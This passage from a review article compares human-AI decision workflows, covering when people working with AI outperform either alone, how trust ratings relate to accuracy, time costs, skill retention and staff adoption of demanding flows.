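In practice, people's mistakes are related to the AI's, which lowers the limit. If they were unrelated, tiebreakers would reject the AI's wrong answers about as often as they are right in general. They rejected only 47%, presumably because the cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) showed theoretically that the flow is most likely to beat both the people and the AI when they are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. If people's answers correlate strongly with each other and with the AI's, the flow can't beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people. In six real datasets, the flow was up to 10 points more accurate than such a vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

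### Do people and AI do better together?

The same problem appears in a much larger body of research. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

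An earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in that meta-analysis, human-AI combinations beat the better partner by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better, and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. The second case should become more common as AI systems overtake people at more tasks. But according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, and tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

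The published results of *AutoAnalysis* don't show whether it matters who answers first. The closest finding is that human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The combinations also had a larger advantage over people working alone when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because studies that divide the work may differ in many other ways, and because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also excluded simple prediction models and scripted AI, which rules out many of the experiments that compare flows directly.

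In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests several reasons why people worsen the decisions of an AI that outperforms them. They feel a need to contribute, particularly if they are legally responsible for the decision, they underestimate the AI's accuracy, and they trust human judgement more. The article still argues against removing people, because that would limit performance to the AI's level when the two might do better together. It proposes letting the AI decide alone when it is confident and the person tends to struggle with similar cases, and leaving the other decisions to the person. This requires good estimates of when each is likely to be right, which are hard to get.

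Organizations also need some independent human answers even when the AI is better, because they have to find out that the AI is right 95% of the time and notice if that changes. Answers people gave without seeing the AI's are much more useful for this than answers from an AI-first flow, which the AI has already influenced.

### Weighing trust against accuracy, time and skill

Trust ratings are at best a weak guide to which tool works. *Help that is not recognized*, a study of decision-support systems, found a serious disconnect between how users rated the systems and how much their performance improved with them. It also cites earlier research in which the link was weak or even negative. An article from Rotterdam School of Management (2014) warns that this could lead to "harmful neglect", where people don't use a helpful tool because they don't notice that it helps.

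There was a similar mismatch with questions about an AI's writing plans, as people preferred the less effective kind. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the more effective kind, which focused on the AI's assumptions, did not increase mental load. So a more careful flow needn't always feel like harder work. People's general openness to opposing evidence sometimes affected their ratings of the AI's work as much as the questions did, which suggests that one design won't suit everyone.

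The extra time is a harder drawback to remove. Answering first seems to make decisions modestly slower. The independent flow adds about a third more judgements, though nobody spends time reading advice. Whether the extra effort is worthwhile depends on the decision. It may be worth making eight extra judgements to get one more mammogram right, but not to get one more beer review right.

A slower flow meant to encourage careful judgement can also make it harder if the workload stays the same. A border guard who has to record a first answer for every passport, with just as many passengers in the queue, has less time to think about each face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people rely more on automation when they are short of time.

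Retained skill is the hardest benefit to weigh because it appears only over months or years. Berger and colleagues argue that answering independently protects people's skills because they keep practising without the AI. They cite early evidence from education that students learn less when they depend on AI, and other research that found better results when people first tried to solve the problem themselves. A human-first flow should offer some of the same protection, but the estimates in *AutoAnalysis* don't cover learning or skill retention.

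People judging defendants and loans apparently learned from the AI's earlier answers. Someone in a strictly independent flow wouldn't see those answers and would lose the chance to learn from them. A designer could restore that chance by showing the AI's answer after the decision is final, preferably along with the correct one.

### Should designers choose flows that people like less?

The case for choosing the more accurate flow over the more trusted one is strongest when a mistake would harm someone other than the user. A patient whose cancer is missed gains nothing from the doctor's satisfaction with the software. Better decisions in such cases justify slightly lower user ratings. The measured differences in trust between flows have also been small, so a designer who picks the more accurate flow will probably lose little trust.

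Against this, a flow improves decisions only if people use it, and *Help that is not recognized* points out that users' opinions are a key driver of whether they do. People also make little use of help that takes an extra step, as the on-request flows for mammograms and face pairs showed. The effect on an organization is roughly:

benefit = share of cases in which people use the flow × improvement per case

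If a demanding flow prevents five mistakes per 100 cases but staff use it for only 40% of their work, it prevents two per 100 overall. An easier flow that prevents three, and that staff use for all of their work, is better. Most experiments that compare flows would not detect this low use, because they last a single session and participants who dislike the procedure have little choice but to continue.

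An employer can make a flow compulsory, but that doesn't guarantee that staff will do the thinking it is meant to prompt. Kunar excluded one participant who gave 82.5% of their answers in the on-request flow in less than a fifth of a second, too fast to have searched a mammogram. Busy staff who must answer before seeing the AI's recommendation could likewise click anything to reach it. The records would then show a human-first flow, even though these staff saw the recommendation before forming their own judgment.
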